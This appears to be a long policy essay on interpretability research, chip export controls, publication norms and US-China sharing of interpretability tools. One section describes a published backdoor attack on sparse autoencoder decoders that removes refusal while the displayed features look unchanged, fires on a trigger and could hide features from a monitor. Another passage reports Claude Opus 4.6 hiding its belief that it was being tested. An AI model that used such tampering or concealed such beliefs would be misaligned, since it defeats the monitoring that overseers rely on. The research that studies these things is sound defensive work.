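Such gains are said to help China get round chip controls. A developer that needs 20% less computing for the same result, roughly the saving reported for Hyena, in effect has 1.25 times as many chips (1 / 0.8 = 1.25).

One way to judge this is to compare it with the normal pace of progress. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that the efficiency of AI algorithms improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a gain of 1.25 takes

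ln 1.25 / ln 6 ≈ 0.125 years,

or about 45 days.

Another is to compare it with the gap in hardware. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The larger site therefore has about 14 times as much. Because efficiency gains multiply, the sensible measure is logarithmic:

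ln 1.25 / ln (1 / 0.07) ≈ 0.08

One such gain closes about 8% of the gap, so closing it completely would take about twelve successive gains. This comparison covers only one site in each country. Each country has many data centres, so the national ratio could be quite different.

| Saving in computing | Equivalent increase in chips | Time at sixfold a year | Share of the gap between the two sites |
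|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (Engram, at equal loss) | 1.09 times | 17 days | 3% |
| 18% (Engram, on one measure of long texts) | 1.22 times | 40 days | 7% |
| 20% | 1.25 times | 45 days | 8% |
| 50% | 2 times | 141 days | 26% |

StreamingLLM's factor of 22.2 does not belong in this table because it applies to generating text rather than training, and the baseline is an unusually slow method. Savings in text generation can still free chips for other work, since a company needs many chips to serve many users. The figures for Engram overestimate interpretability's contribution because they include the gains from the whole design.

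This assumes that only the Chinese side benefits. If the method is public and both sides adopt it, their effective computing becomes 7 × 1.25 and 100 × 1.25, and the ratio is still 7%. If the Chinese side gains a factor of 1.25 and its rival only 1.1, the ratio rises to about 8%.

That could happen in at least two ways. The leading laboratory may already have found the same method in private, in which case publication helps only its competitors. Or the method may save something the other side is particularly short of. Engram can keep its tables in ordinary computer memory instead of the scarcer memory on the AI chips. When Cheng and colleagues did this with a table of 100 billion weights, the model ran at most 2.8% slower. A developer whose chips have little memory would probably value this more than one with plenty of chips. But a Chinese company made this discovery and published the code,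 so American developers can use it too.

Publishing an efficiency gain can leave the balance between rivals unchanged and still reduce the time available to make AI safe. Suppose a dangerous capability appears once a developer has used 100 units of computing on training. After a 20% saving it takes 80 units, and both countries reach it sooner, by about 45 days at the sixfold rate, or less if they are also acquiring more chips.

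### Amodei's argument for chip controls

RAND worries that interpretability weakens chip controls. In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that chip controls could help interpretability by giving democracies a clear lead. They could use part of that lead, he wrote, to make interpretability reliable before they build much more powerful AI. He thought well-enforced controls could provide a lead of one or two years. If the United States and China were level, he expected competition to rule out any slowdown.

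The two arguments are compatible, and the sizes of their effects can be roughly compared. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a fourteenfold difference in computing is equivalent to about a year and a half of algorithmic progress. That lead is within Amodei's range, although comparing two sites is a crude way to estimate it. A 20% saving that only China could use would shorten the lead by about 45 days, but a published saving would not shorten it if both sides benefited equally.

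A weakness in Amodei's argument is that a lead gives interpretability research more time only if the leader slows down. Companies in the same country also compete with each other, and chip controls against China don't reduce that competition.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for some of them, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse, but it kept the stricter policy for more powerful chips. A licence that gave a Chinese laboratory 25% more computing power would help it as much as an efficiency gain that cut its computing needs by 20%, but the licence would give its American competitors no matching benefit.

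## Anthropic's publications: sharing methods, withholding findings about models

Governments can refuse to license a chip, but they rarely decide whether a laboratory publishes a discovery about how models work. Laboratories could compromise by sharing interpretability methods and keeping findings about particular frontier models private. A rival could then study its own models without learning much about anyone else's. Anthropic is a good test of this idea because it sells frontier models and has published much of the best-known interpretability research. It has, however, published many findings about its Claude models, and it mainly withholds details of how it builds them.

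### Three publications

Sparse autoencoders had worked on a tiny one-layer model by 2023, but nobody knew whether they would work on a commercial one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, using the version customers were then using. They published the formulas, including a correction to the penalty on features. If the penalty depends on strength alone, training can divide a feature's strength by ten and make its direction ten times as long, which cuts that feature's penalty by 90% without changing the reconstruction. They therefore multiplied each feature's strength by the length of its direction when calculating the penalty.

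They also reported what share of the features in each dictionary were dead, meaning never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary was eight times the size of the middle one but had only about 4.3 times as many working features. Another laboratory could use such figures to avoid wasting computing power on its own dictionaries. The study also described individual features, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge and others that responded to backdoors in code, deception and biological weapons. Templeton and colleagues warned that a feature for lying doesn't show that the model lies. Even so, Anthropic published these findings about a particular frontier model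 while that model was on sale.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) went from finding features to following a computation from the prompt to the answer. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features stand in for the blocks that process each token's activations separately. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and helps reproduce the output of that layer's block and all later ones. For a given prompt, a feature's contribution to a later feature is its strength times a connecting weight. A feature with strength 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1, and another with strength 3 and a weight of −0.2 contributes −0.6, so together they give the later feature an input of 0.4.

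A graph of all these contributions can have millions of links, even for a short prompt. Pruning removes about nine in ten of the features and other nodes, and the remaining graph still explains about 80% of the behaviour. The method doesn't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. When the transcoder fully replaced the original blocks in a small research model, the modified model predicted the same next token as the original for only half of the test prompts.

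Ameisen and colleagues shared the formulas, the pruning procedure and the code for an interactive display. Circuit Tracer, an open-source library for drawing these graphs on open-weight models, followed the same year. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, included it in its releases. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode then replicated and extended the work.

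The most recent of the three publications, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), describes a method that needs no dictionary. Researchers had largely given up on reading individual neurons, the units inside those same blocks, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what each neuron adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Their example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of a Llama model from Meta, which adds the name "John" both when a text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns the Gospel writer.

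In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested how useful neurons in open-weight models are for safety work. Steering the models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but generally better than a keyword search.

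| Publication | Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet study, May 2024 | Formulas, dictionary sizes, advice on scaling, example features | The model's weights, size, architecture and training data; units on some plots |
| Circuit tracing, March 2025 | Formulas, pruning procedure, display code, dictionary sizes, example graphs | The weights, architecture and training data of Claude 3.5 Haiku; the cost of training its transcoder |
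| Neuron-basis work, November 2026 | Method, general findings, the exact location of an example neuron | Little, because the example neuron and the models in Part 2 are public |

### What Anthropic says about withholding

Templeton and colleagues give the clearest explanation for withholding details. They write that because Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons", they did not report its size, left units off certain plots and used a simplified tokenizer. A government would want to separate these two reasons, since a model's size may be a valuable commercial secret without being dangerous for a rival state to know.

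In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a general statement of its position, Anthropic says that it usually doesn't publish research aimed at making models more capable. This policy sorts research by its purpose. Interpretability research aims at understanding and safety, so the policy allows its publication, whatever other people later do with it. It would also have allowed Anthropic to publish its description of induction heads.

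The interpretability team also publishes early. It posts regular updates and asks readers to treat them like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented the J++ lens, a tool for reading which concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers, in the October edition of *Circuits Updates*. They released the code and the fitted lenses, along with a demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Publishing early lets other researchers correct or extend the work quickly, but the uses of such work are also the hardest to foresee, because the people who produced it have only begun to explore it.

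Anthropic also publishes its findings about frontier models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. They used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic published these cases, along with the training code and trained versions of the tool for popular open models.

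More such findings are likely. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved from a long-term attempt to understand models completely towards work that could help safety within about 18 months, including investigating why Claude models misbehave and explaining the causes to the public. The update also mentions that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is a safety warning, because people who read a model's written reasoning may miss more, but it also reveals what a frontier model can do.

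### The dispute over publishing

Anthropic's practice falls between two positions from 2023. Hobbhahn and Chan would decide case by case whether to publish, comparing how much the work advances alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with how much it advances capabilities. They expect a few decisions to matter much more than all the others, so a laboratory's good record is weak evidence that its publishing is safe. If one interpretability paper in twenty led to a large gain in capabilities, a laboratory that published five would still have a 77% chance of seeing no such gain (0.95^5 ≈ 0.77).

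They also thought that sparse coding methods, which include sparse autoencoders, were less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight that let people read features everywhere in a network. By that standard, the neuron-basis work needed a more careful review than the Sonnet study, although the neuron-basis work revealed much less about Anthropic's products.

Nate Soares wanted stricter limits. He supported interpretability research but asked that work which could significantly advance the frontier be shared only within a network of committed researchers. He granted that keeping work closed slows research, and guessed that the field was not yet close to producing such work. But he expected that interpretability good enough to matter strategically would produce serious gains in capability before it made AI safe. Researchers would therefore have to stop publishing before the safety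 benefits arrived, at a moment that would be hard to recognise. He thought it much more important to keep ordinary capabilities research private.

In the discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's post, several people replied that openness builds the field. One argued that publishing improves the balance almost by default, because so few people worked on interpretability and so many on capabilities. An academic pointed out that professors and students will publish something anyway, and preferred that it be interpretability. Another participant cited the argument that interpretability tools improve as cars and software libraries did, through thousands of small changes by their users. Someone who holds this view can accept that open tools would bring new capabilities forward by, say, six months, if they also let everyone easily look inside their models.

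A critic of this view called Anthropic's research on transformers great but thought publishing it was probably harmful, pointing to Hyena. He preferred workshops with invited guests. When another participant asked how a closed group could work outside a single organisation, he suggested a forum with approved readers and legal agreements, but admitted that he couldn't picture it working.

Within months of the circuit tracing papers, five organisations, some of them competitors, worked on the same method. This supports the case for openness, at least on its benefits. The collaboration resembled the network Soares had in mind, except that outsiders could also read the results, including laboratories that had made no promises.

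(Neel Nanda and Stephen Casper both questioned the emphasis on publication. Research that is too risky to publish, they argued, is often research that people should not do in the first place. A laboratory chooses its projects long before it has anything to withhold.)

### What a demonstration reveals

Methods are hard to separate from findings in practice, because researchers have to show that a method works. Ameisen and colleagues demonstrated circuit tracing with a fictional organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, whose acronym the model completed correctly with "DAG". To explain the result, they had to say that their research model's tokenizer marks capital letters with a special "Caps Lock" token, so the model had actually predicted "dag". The disclosure is harmless, but the Sonnet study had used a simplified tokenizer to avoid revealing such details.

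Numbers can reveal more. Ameisen and colleagues published the cost of training transcoders for Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models, but not for Claude. Each feature in a transcoder has one list of weights for reading and, on average, about half as many lists for writing as the model has layers. Every list is as long as the model's own lists of activations, a length called the width. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, which gives

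cost ≈ 6 × tokens × features × width × (1 + layers / 2)

For the smaller Gemma model, they give 1 billion tokens, 2 million features and a cost of 3.8 × 10^20 operations. From these a reader can work out that

width × (1 + layers / 2) ≈ 3.8 × 10^20 / (6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^6) ≈ 31,700.

Google has published the true values, a width of 2,304 and 26 layers, which give 2,304 × 14 = 32,256. The estimate is off by less than 2%.

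Ameisen and colleagues report that their largest transcoder on Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. They omit only the training compute, which would have let anyone estimate a combination of the model's width and depth, and from that a plausible range for its size. The Sonnet study may have left units off some plots for the same reason, since the compute needed to train a sparse autoencoder also depends on the model's width.

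Some interpretability tools can't be released separately from the model. The two halves of a natural language autoencoder start as copies of the model they explain, so releasing the version for Claude Opus 4.6 would amount to releasing a modified Claude Opus 4.6.

Researchers can avoid these leaks by demonstrating their methods on open-weight models, as Shone and Dunlap did. But outsiders then don't know whether a method works on the models they are most worried about. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum post about similar work on neurons by the company Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that outsiders can't tell whether the techniques apply to models with secret architectures. The Sonnet study was valuable largely because it answered this question for sparse autoencoders. The answer also helped competitors, who learned that the method was worth paying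 for at scale.

### General findings and facts about one model

A publication's usefulness to a rival depends partly on whether it contains a method or a finding. It also depends on whether the content applies to transformers in general or to one model.

| | General | Specific to one model |
|---|---|---|
| **Method** | Ameisen and colleagues: how to trace a computation in a transformer | Ayonrinde and Lindsey: a J++ lens fitted to Qwen3.6-27B |
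| **Finding** | Olsson and colleagues: induction heads continue repeated patterns | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so |

The compromise would release methods and withhold findings about particular models. It has no rule for findings that apply to models in general, which carry the greatest risk of helping a rival build better models. The finding about induction heads, for example, influenced the design of H3 and Hyena, and any laboratory could use it without knowing anything else about Anthropic's models. The finding about Opus 4.6 might help an attacker who wants to know what Claude notices, but it doesn't help a competitor build a cheaper or more capable model.

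Methods and findings are also hard to separate. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the original version of the J++ lens and used it to argue that language models keep a small set of internal representations available for reasoning and report. Releasing that method while withholding the finding would only delay others from learning it, since the next person to use the method on an open model may discover the same thing. Facts about one model can also be general. In 2023, Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* reported that features are largely universal between models, so lessons from one may apply to others.

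The neuron-basis work shows how a general finding can save a rival money. If a model's neurons are readable, a laboratory can for some purposes skip training a transcoder, which can take thousands of chip-hours. The saving applies to studying models, not training them. It would help a Chinese laboratory check its models for deception as much as it would help with anything else.

Secrecy at Anthropic would also have achieved little here, because related work was already public when its posts came out in late November. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) made a broader case for neurons, based partly on the Chinese models Qwen3-32B and Kimi K3.

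It is unclear how general the finding is. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Someone following a large model's computation would therefore have more neurons to read, even if each were easy to understand. Researchers could measure this because the weights were public, and only the developers can repeat it on the largest closed models.

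The compromise gets the priorities partly wrong for cooperation between rival states. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) describes his primary concern as authoritarian governments building more powerful AI than the United States and using it for military superiority or repression. Someone who shares that concern should review general findings most carefully before publishing them. The restrictions Anthropic has explained protect the design of its own models. They stop competitors from copying those models, but they don't stop a rival from using a general discovery to improve its next model.

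Keeping every finding about a particular model private would also withhold information that a rival government has good reason to want. Developers who read that Claude can hide its belief that it is being tested know to look for the same behavior in their own models, and they can use the published code to do so. A Chinese laboratory could run that check without learning how many layers Claude has.

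## Open interpretability tools used by American and Chinese researchers

American and Chinese researchers use the same few interpretability libraries, many of the same open-weight models, and feature dictionaries that others have already trained. A Chinese laboratory therefore does not have to write all the software it needs to study the inner workings of its models. This sharing developed without an agreement between governments, as researchers in one country published their work and researchers in the other downloaded it, adapted it and often published the result.

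### TransformerLens, SAELens and Neuronpedia

Much of this work starts with TransformerLens, a library that Neel Nanda created. It names each point in a model where activations pass, such as the output of the first layer. A researcher can record or replace the activation at any of these points, which is enough to train a probe or steer the model.

Older versions of TransformerLens reimplemented every model design separately, which took a lot of work and could introduce errors. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes a new version that works with each model's original code instead. The library supported about two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out, and it now supports 48 architectures and 9,000 models, including Qwen and DeepSeek. An American researcher can therefore study a Chinese model with much the same commands they would use for an American one.

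Researchers can use Decode Research's *SAELens* to train sparse autoencoders and to load those that others have trained. Its stated purposes include making it easier to create safe and aligned AI systems. Neuronpedia, the website that also hosts the circuit tracing tool, lets people browse the autoencoders' features without writing code.

### From Gemma Scope to Llama Scope

Dictionaries cost much more to produce than this software. If a model's activations at each layer consist of 4,096 two-byte numbers, each token produces about 8 kilobytes per layer. A billion tokens in a 32-layer model produce about 260 terabytes of activations before dictionary training begins.

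Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote in *Gemma Scope* (2024) that this kind of cost was limiting research outside industry. They trained autoencoders for all layers of two of Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models and some layers of a third, and released them publicly. VentureBeat's *DeepMind's Gemma Scope peers under the hood of large language models* reports a total of more than 400 autoencoders and 30 million features.

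In October 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai released a similar collection, Llama Scope, for an American model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The team trained autoencoders of two sizes at four positions in each of the model's 32 layers, for a total of 256 autoencoders with about 21 million features.

OpenMOSS's library, *Language-Model-SAEs*, relies heavily on TransformerLens and includes a modified copy of it. The developers also credit SAELens, under its earlier name, with inspiring much of the design. They added support for Huawei's Ascend chips, so a laboratory that cannot buy Nvidia's can still use the library.

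The Fudan team has also published findings that others can use to train dictionaries, including dictionaries for American models. In August 2025 it reported that many dead features in dictionaries for attention layers arise because attention outputs vary in relatively few directions, and it proposed starting the training within those directions.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights, and adds transcoders. To produce it, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion weights. Few universities could afford this, so free dictionaries help academics in both countries more than they help large companies.

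### Alibaba's Qwen-Scope

Alibaba released its own autoencoders in 2026. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 groups of them for seven Qwen models. Each group has one autoencoder per layer, for a total of 544. Each autoencoder represents an activation with only its 50 or 100 strongest features. To avoid dead features, the team followed a method that OpenAI researchers had published in 2024.

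| Collection | Made by | Models | Autoencoders | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Google DeepMind | Google's Gemma 2 | More than 400 | More than 30 million |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Fudan University | Meta's Llama 3.1 8B | 256 | About 21 million |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Alibaba | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 544 | About 37 million |

The figures in the last column are higher than the number of concepts researchers have found, because dictionaries for neighbouring layers often contain the same ones. Gemma Scope 2 is larger than any collection in the table. It has a trillion weights, about four times the roughly 250 billion in Qwen-Scope.

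American and British tools now include Alibaba's dictionaries. Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* page in the SAELens documentation lists the dictionaries for that model and uses TransformerLens's names to show where in the model each belongs. Neuronpedia offers Qwen-Scope alongside releases from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It also offers dictionaries that Adam Karvonen and David Chanin, two researchers outside Alibaba, trained for Qwen models. American companies use Qwen models too, as Anthropic did when it demonstrated its J++ lens.

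### From safety tool to development tool

The subtitle of the Qwen-Scope report refers to turning features into "development tools", and Alibaba Cloud says in its announcement that interpretability can be "one of the core engines driving model evolution". Deng and colleagues report results for several uses of features in model development.

Some open interpretability tools can be used to inspect data or tests with little computing. A few features identified toxic English text with an F1 score above 0.90 without further training (a score of 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms). Features can also show when two tests overlap. Of the features active on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 63% are also active on the harder MATH test, but only 10% of the features active on MATH are also active on GSM8K. A developer who already uses MATH can therefore drop GSM8K and save some computing.

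Researchers also use these tools to change models. Qwen models occasionally slip into Chinese when answering in another language. Deng and colleagues found the features that represent Chinese and penalized the models for activating them during training on other languages. The share of answers with unwanted Chinese fell from 0.81% to 0.22% in a model with 1.7 billion weights, but only from 0.96% to 0.66% in one with 8 billion.

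They also used steering during training to teach models not to repeat themselves endlessly. In the kind of reinforcement learning they used, a model writes several answers to the same question and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the average. If it writes four good answers that each get a reward of 1, none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing. If steering makes the fourth answer repeat itself and get 0, the average falls to 0.75. The repetitive answer is then 0.75 below average and the others are 0.25 above it, which teaches the model to avoid repetition. Ordinary training rarely teaches this because models seldom fall into endless repetition by chance.

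Repetition fell much further with this method than with ordinary reinforcement learning in all three models they tested. Its effect on general ability was mixed. These are the results for the largest, which has 30 billion weights:

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary method | With steered bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics in several languages | 76.6 | 77.6 | 82.4 |
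| Following instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | 71.3 |
| General knowledge | 51.8 | 51.4 | 52.2 |

The mathematics score is evidence of a capability gain from a technique developed largely for safety. Features helped Deng and colleagues remove a fault but did not give the model a new skill. The researchers had first tried the reverse, steering the model towards better answers for it to imitate. This failed because steering could not produce correct answers to problems that needed several exact steps, and it could make the text less fluent.

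Even their safety experiment partly improved the model's usefulness to customers. They looked for safety-related features that the existing training examples never activated, and had another model write examples to activate them. Safety accuracy, the average of the scores for resisting harmful requests and answering harmless ones, was 77.75% after training on 4,000 real examples and 4,000 of the new ones, compared with 71.75% after training on 8,000 real ones. The whole gain came from wrongly refusing fewer harmless requests (20.5% instead of 34.5%), while harmful requests succeeded slightly more often (24% instead of 22%).

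RAND's worry that developers can repurpose safety work is justified in this case. But withholding Gemma Scope would not have prevented the repurposing, since Alibaba trained its own dictionaries on its own data and mainly needed methods that were already public. Alibaba then published its results, so American developers can use the same techniques.

### Little joint work

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish collaboration, in which the parties pursue a shared goal jointly, from coordination, in which they acknowledge shared views or agree on common goals but work in parallel. The exchange of tools fits neither definition well. Most of it is parallel work on common material. Fudan did not need Meta's help to study Llama, and Alibaba did not have to agree on anything with Decode Research.

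Co-authorship measures collaboration more directly. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the country whose researchers most often co-author AI safety papers with Americans, and it has kept that position since. Most American safety papers, however, have no foreign co-author. The data are also limited evidence about interpretability because they cover AI safety as a whole. They omit 2023 and 2024, for which the figures were incomplete, and so end before any of the collections of dictionaries existed.

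Download counts show how much people use the tools but not where those people are. DepScope's *transformer_lens* page recorded 19,775 downloads a week in April 2026, and DepScope gives 18,241 for SAELens. DepScope doesn't break down either figure by country, and the two overlap because SAELens needs TransformerLens and usually installs it automatically. One of the 14 Qwen-Scope groups had 168 downloads in a month, according to a mirror of Qwen's page, so its audience may be small.

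Counting code contributions by country would be just as difficult, because open-source contributors don't have to say where they live. A count of contributions to an original project would also miss work on modified copies. For example, Fudan's library includes a modified TransformerLens, which is Chinese work on British and American code.

Ideas have also come from China to the United States, including one that all these tools depend on. Each layer of a transformer adds to a token's list of numbers, a design that comes from the deep residual networks introduced by a team at Microsoft Research Asia in 2015. Bucknall and colleagues use that laboratory, an American company's research centre in China, as an example of cooperation in industry. It was a full collaboration, in which people from both countries worked in one organisation. Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope did not come from a comparable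 collaboration.

### Export rules and the advantage of publishing

American export law mostly does not restrict this exchange. The Export Administration Regulations control certain goods, software and technical knowledge, but they generally exclude published material, meaning material that is available to the public without limits on further sharing. They also exclude fundamental research, which is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons.

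TransformerLens, SAELens and Gemma Scope are all public, so the first exclusion applies to them. Even a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List, such as Huawei, can download them without breaking these regulations, because the list restricts only items that the regulations cover.

The exclusions depend on openness, not on how useful the work is to a rival. If Google kept a dictionary private and sent it to a single Chinese laboratory, the exclusion for published material would not apply. The transfer might still be legal without a licence, but someone would have to check. According to Bucknall and colleagues, universities may ask academics to check their foreign partners against sanctions lists and their subject against the Commerce Control List. A researcher who wants to share a tool with a colleague in Shanghai can avoid much of this checking by publishing the tool openly.

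This creates an incentive to publish openly rather than share work selectively. A trusted circle of the kind Hobbhahn and Chan recommended would face more legal difficulty than a public website if it included Chinese researchers, even though the website has no control over who uses the work.

Pressure also comes from organisations that exclude people whom the export rules allow to take part, which they may do because they fear a penalty. In 2019 the IEEE, a US-based engineering association that runs many journals and conferences, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers after the Commerce Department added the company to its Entity List. The IEEE reversed the decision within days, once the department had clarified the rules.

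Companies can also refuse to serve Chinese customers. In September 2025 Anthropic barred firms that are more than half owned by Chinese companies from using its models, even if the firms are based elsewhere. Such restrictions could affect interpretability research because researchers often use a strong model to name the features in a dictionary. Deng and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to write their safety examples. They got very similar results with Google's Gemini, so a good Chinese model could probably work too.

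Restrictions on Chinese open-weight models would affect American researchers. In November 2026, The Record reported that the Republican chairs of two US House committees had recommended barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A university laboratory with federal contracts might stop using Qwen as a precaution, even though the recommended restrictions would not ban research on it.

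China's side of the exchange also has conditions. TransformerLens and SAELens use the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the code. Qwen-Scope has Qwen's own licence, and the terms in the Qwen-Scope report forbid using interpretability tools "to interfere with model capabilities" for non-scientific purposes and ban harmful content that violates "socialist core values". Anyone who breaks the terms automatically loses permission to use the dictionaries, and the project's owner reserves the right to interpret the terms. An American company that steered a Qwen model to discuss subjects China censors might lose that permission.

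### Tampering with a dictionary

People who load a stranger's dictionary into a model also trust that it won't change the model's behavior. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) altered dictionaries for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models so that a model using an altered dictionary added unrequested code to its answers. They changed only the decoder, which rebuilds activations from features, and left the encoder and the model unchanged.

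The earlier example with two numbers shows why inspecting the features would not reveal this. There, the activation (1, 3) had strengths of 3 for refusal and 1 for casual wording. Suppose an attacker changes the decoder's direction for casual wording from (−0.8, 0.6) to (−2.6, −1.8). Both strengths stay the same, but the decoder now returns

3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (−2.6, −1.8) = (−0.8, 0.6).

The display still shows strong refusal, while the later layers receive an activation with no refusal in it. In this tiny example, the squared error rises from 0 to 9, which would reveal the attack. But Ahlers and colleagues found that a strong backdoor in real dictionaries can change several standard quality measures relatively little.

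The attack works only if the user feeds the rebuilt activation back into the model, as some steering methods do. Someone who only reads the feature strengths is safe from it, though an attacker who could change the encoder might hide a feature from a monitor.

Users can easily check whether someone has replaced a file in Fudan's library, because the download page gives each file's digital fingerprint and the version of the source code it came from. This does not protect them against a dishonest author. They can also compare the model's behaviour with and without the dictionary, but might miss a backdoor that activates only when the prompt contains a trigger. Ahlers and colleagues built such a backdoor, with a year as the trigger.

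These risks give rivals reason to be careful with tools they use to make decisions, such as whether a model is safe to release. They matter less in basic research, where others can repeat an experiment with a different dictionary. For an inspection, each side could train its own dictionary for the same open-weight model instead of relying on the other's, though this would duplicate the work.

### The cost of closing the tools

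Restricting the tools now would not take them away from Chinese laboratories. The Chinese code-hosting site GitCode has a copy of TransformerLens, Fudan has its own modified version, and Alibaba distributes Qwen-Scope through its own platform, ModelScope, and the American site Hugging Face. But Chinese users would lose later improvements and future collections like Gemma Scope 2. A company of Alibaba's size could replace these more easily than a university could.

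Closing the exchange would also make the tools harder to check. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether a few massive activations, like those that accompany attention sinks, distort the usual measure of how well a dictionary works. It compares 44 published dictionaries, including ones from Google, Fudan and OpenAI, and separately tests six from Qwen-Scope. Such a comparison is possible only if people outside each organisation can download its dictionaries.

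Although Qwen-Scope is an open release, outsiders cannot reproduce its training exactly, because Alibaba used private data and did not state the exact threshold above which it excluded very large activations. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers an alternative set of dictionaries, trained on public text, for Qwen3 models. They cover versions trained to follow instructions, which are closer to what people use, whereas six of the seven models in Qwen-Scope are base models without that training.

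American users have their own reasons to want this work to continue. The House committee chairs who called Chinese open-weight models a security risk also reported that American companies large and small were adopting them. If those companies keep using Qwen, they will need people who can examine its internals, and Alibaba's dictionaries save those people much of the initial work.

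## Goodfire and the sale of interpretability

Alibaba gives its dictionaries away and uses features to improve its own models. Goodfire, a San Francisco company, sells this kind of work to others. If customers pay for interpretability because it makes their models better than their competitors', it is no longer pre-competitive research. But Goodfire and laboratories that could compete with it also publish many of their results.

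### Investors, customers and a rejected offer

Goodfire was founded in 2024. Thomas McGrath, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, had led a research team at Google DeepMind. In 2025, less than a year after its founding, the company raised $50 million. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures as the lead investor and Anthropic as another investor. In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its announcement of that round, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, gives an incomplete list of investors that does not include Anthropic.

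OpenAI later considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, at least four times its February valuation, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, had spoken with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI staff were investigating how the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable another way.

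Goodfire's first platform was Ember. The company now sells Silico, which has versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision. Some customers want to understand, change and monitor a model they are building, while others want to find out what a scientific model has learned from its data. Goodfire examined a model that the company Prima Mente had trained on epigenetic data (records of chemical marks that affect which genes are active) and identified a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. It also lists Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute as partners.

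### A probe as a reward

In February 2026 Goodfire published a technique called reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), which uses probes to train a model. Goodfire first applied it to hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as facts. Reinforcement learning works well in mathematics because a program can check the answer at almost no cost. Checking a biography takes a person or a capable model with web search, which is too slow and expensive to do millions of times. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced most of this checking with probes. They worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion weights.

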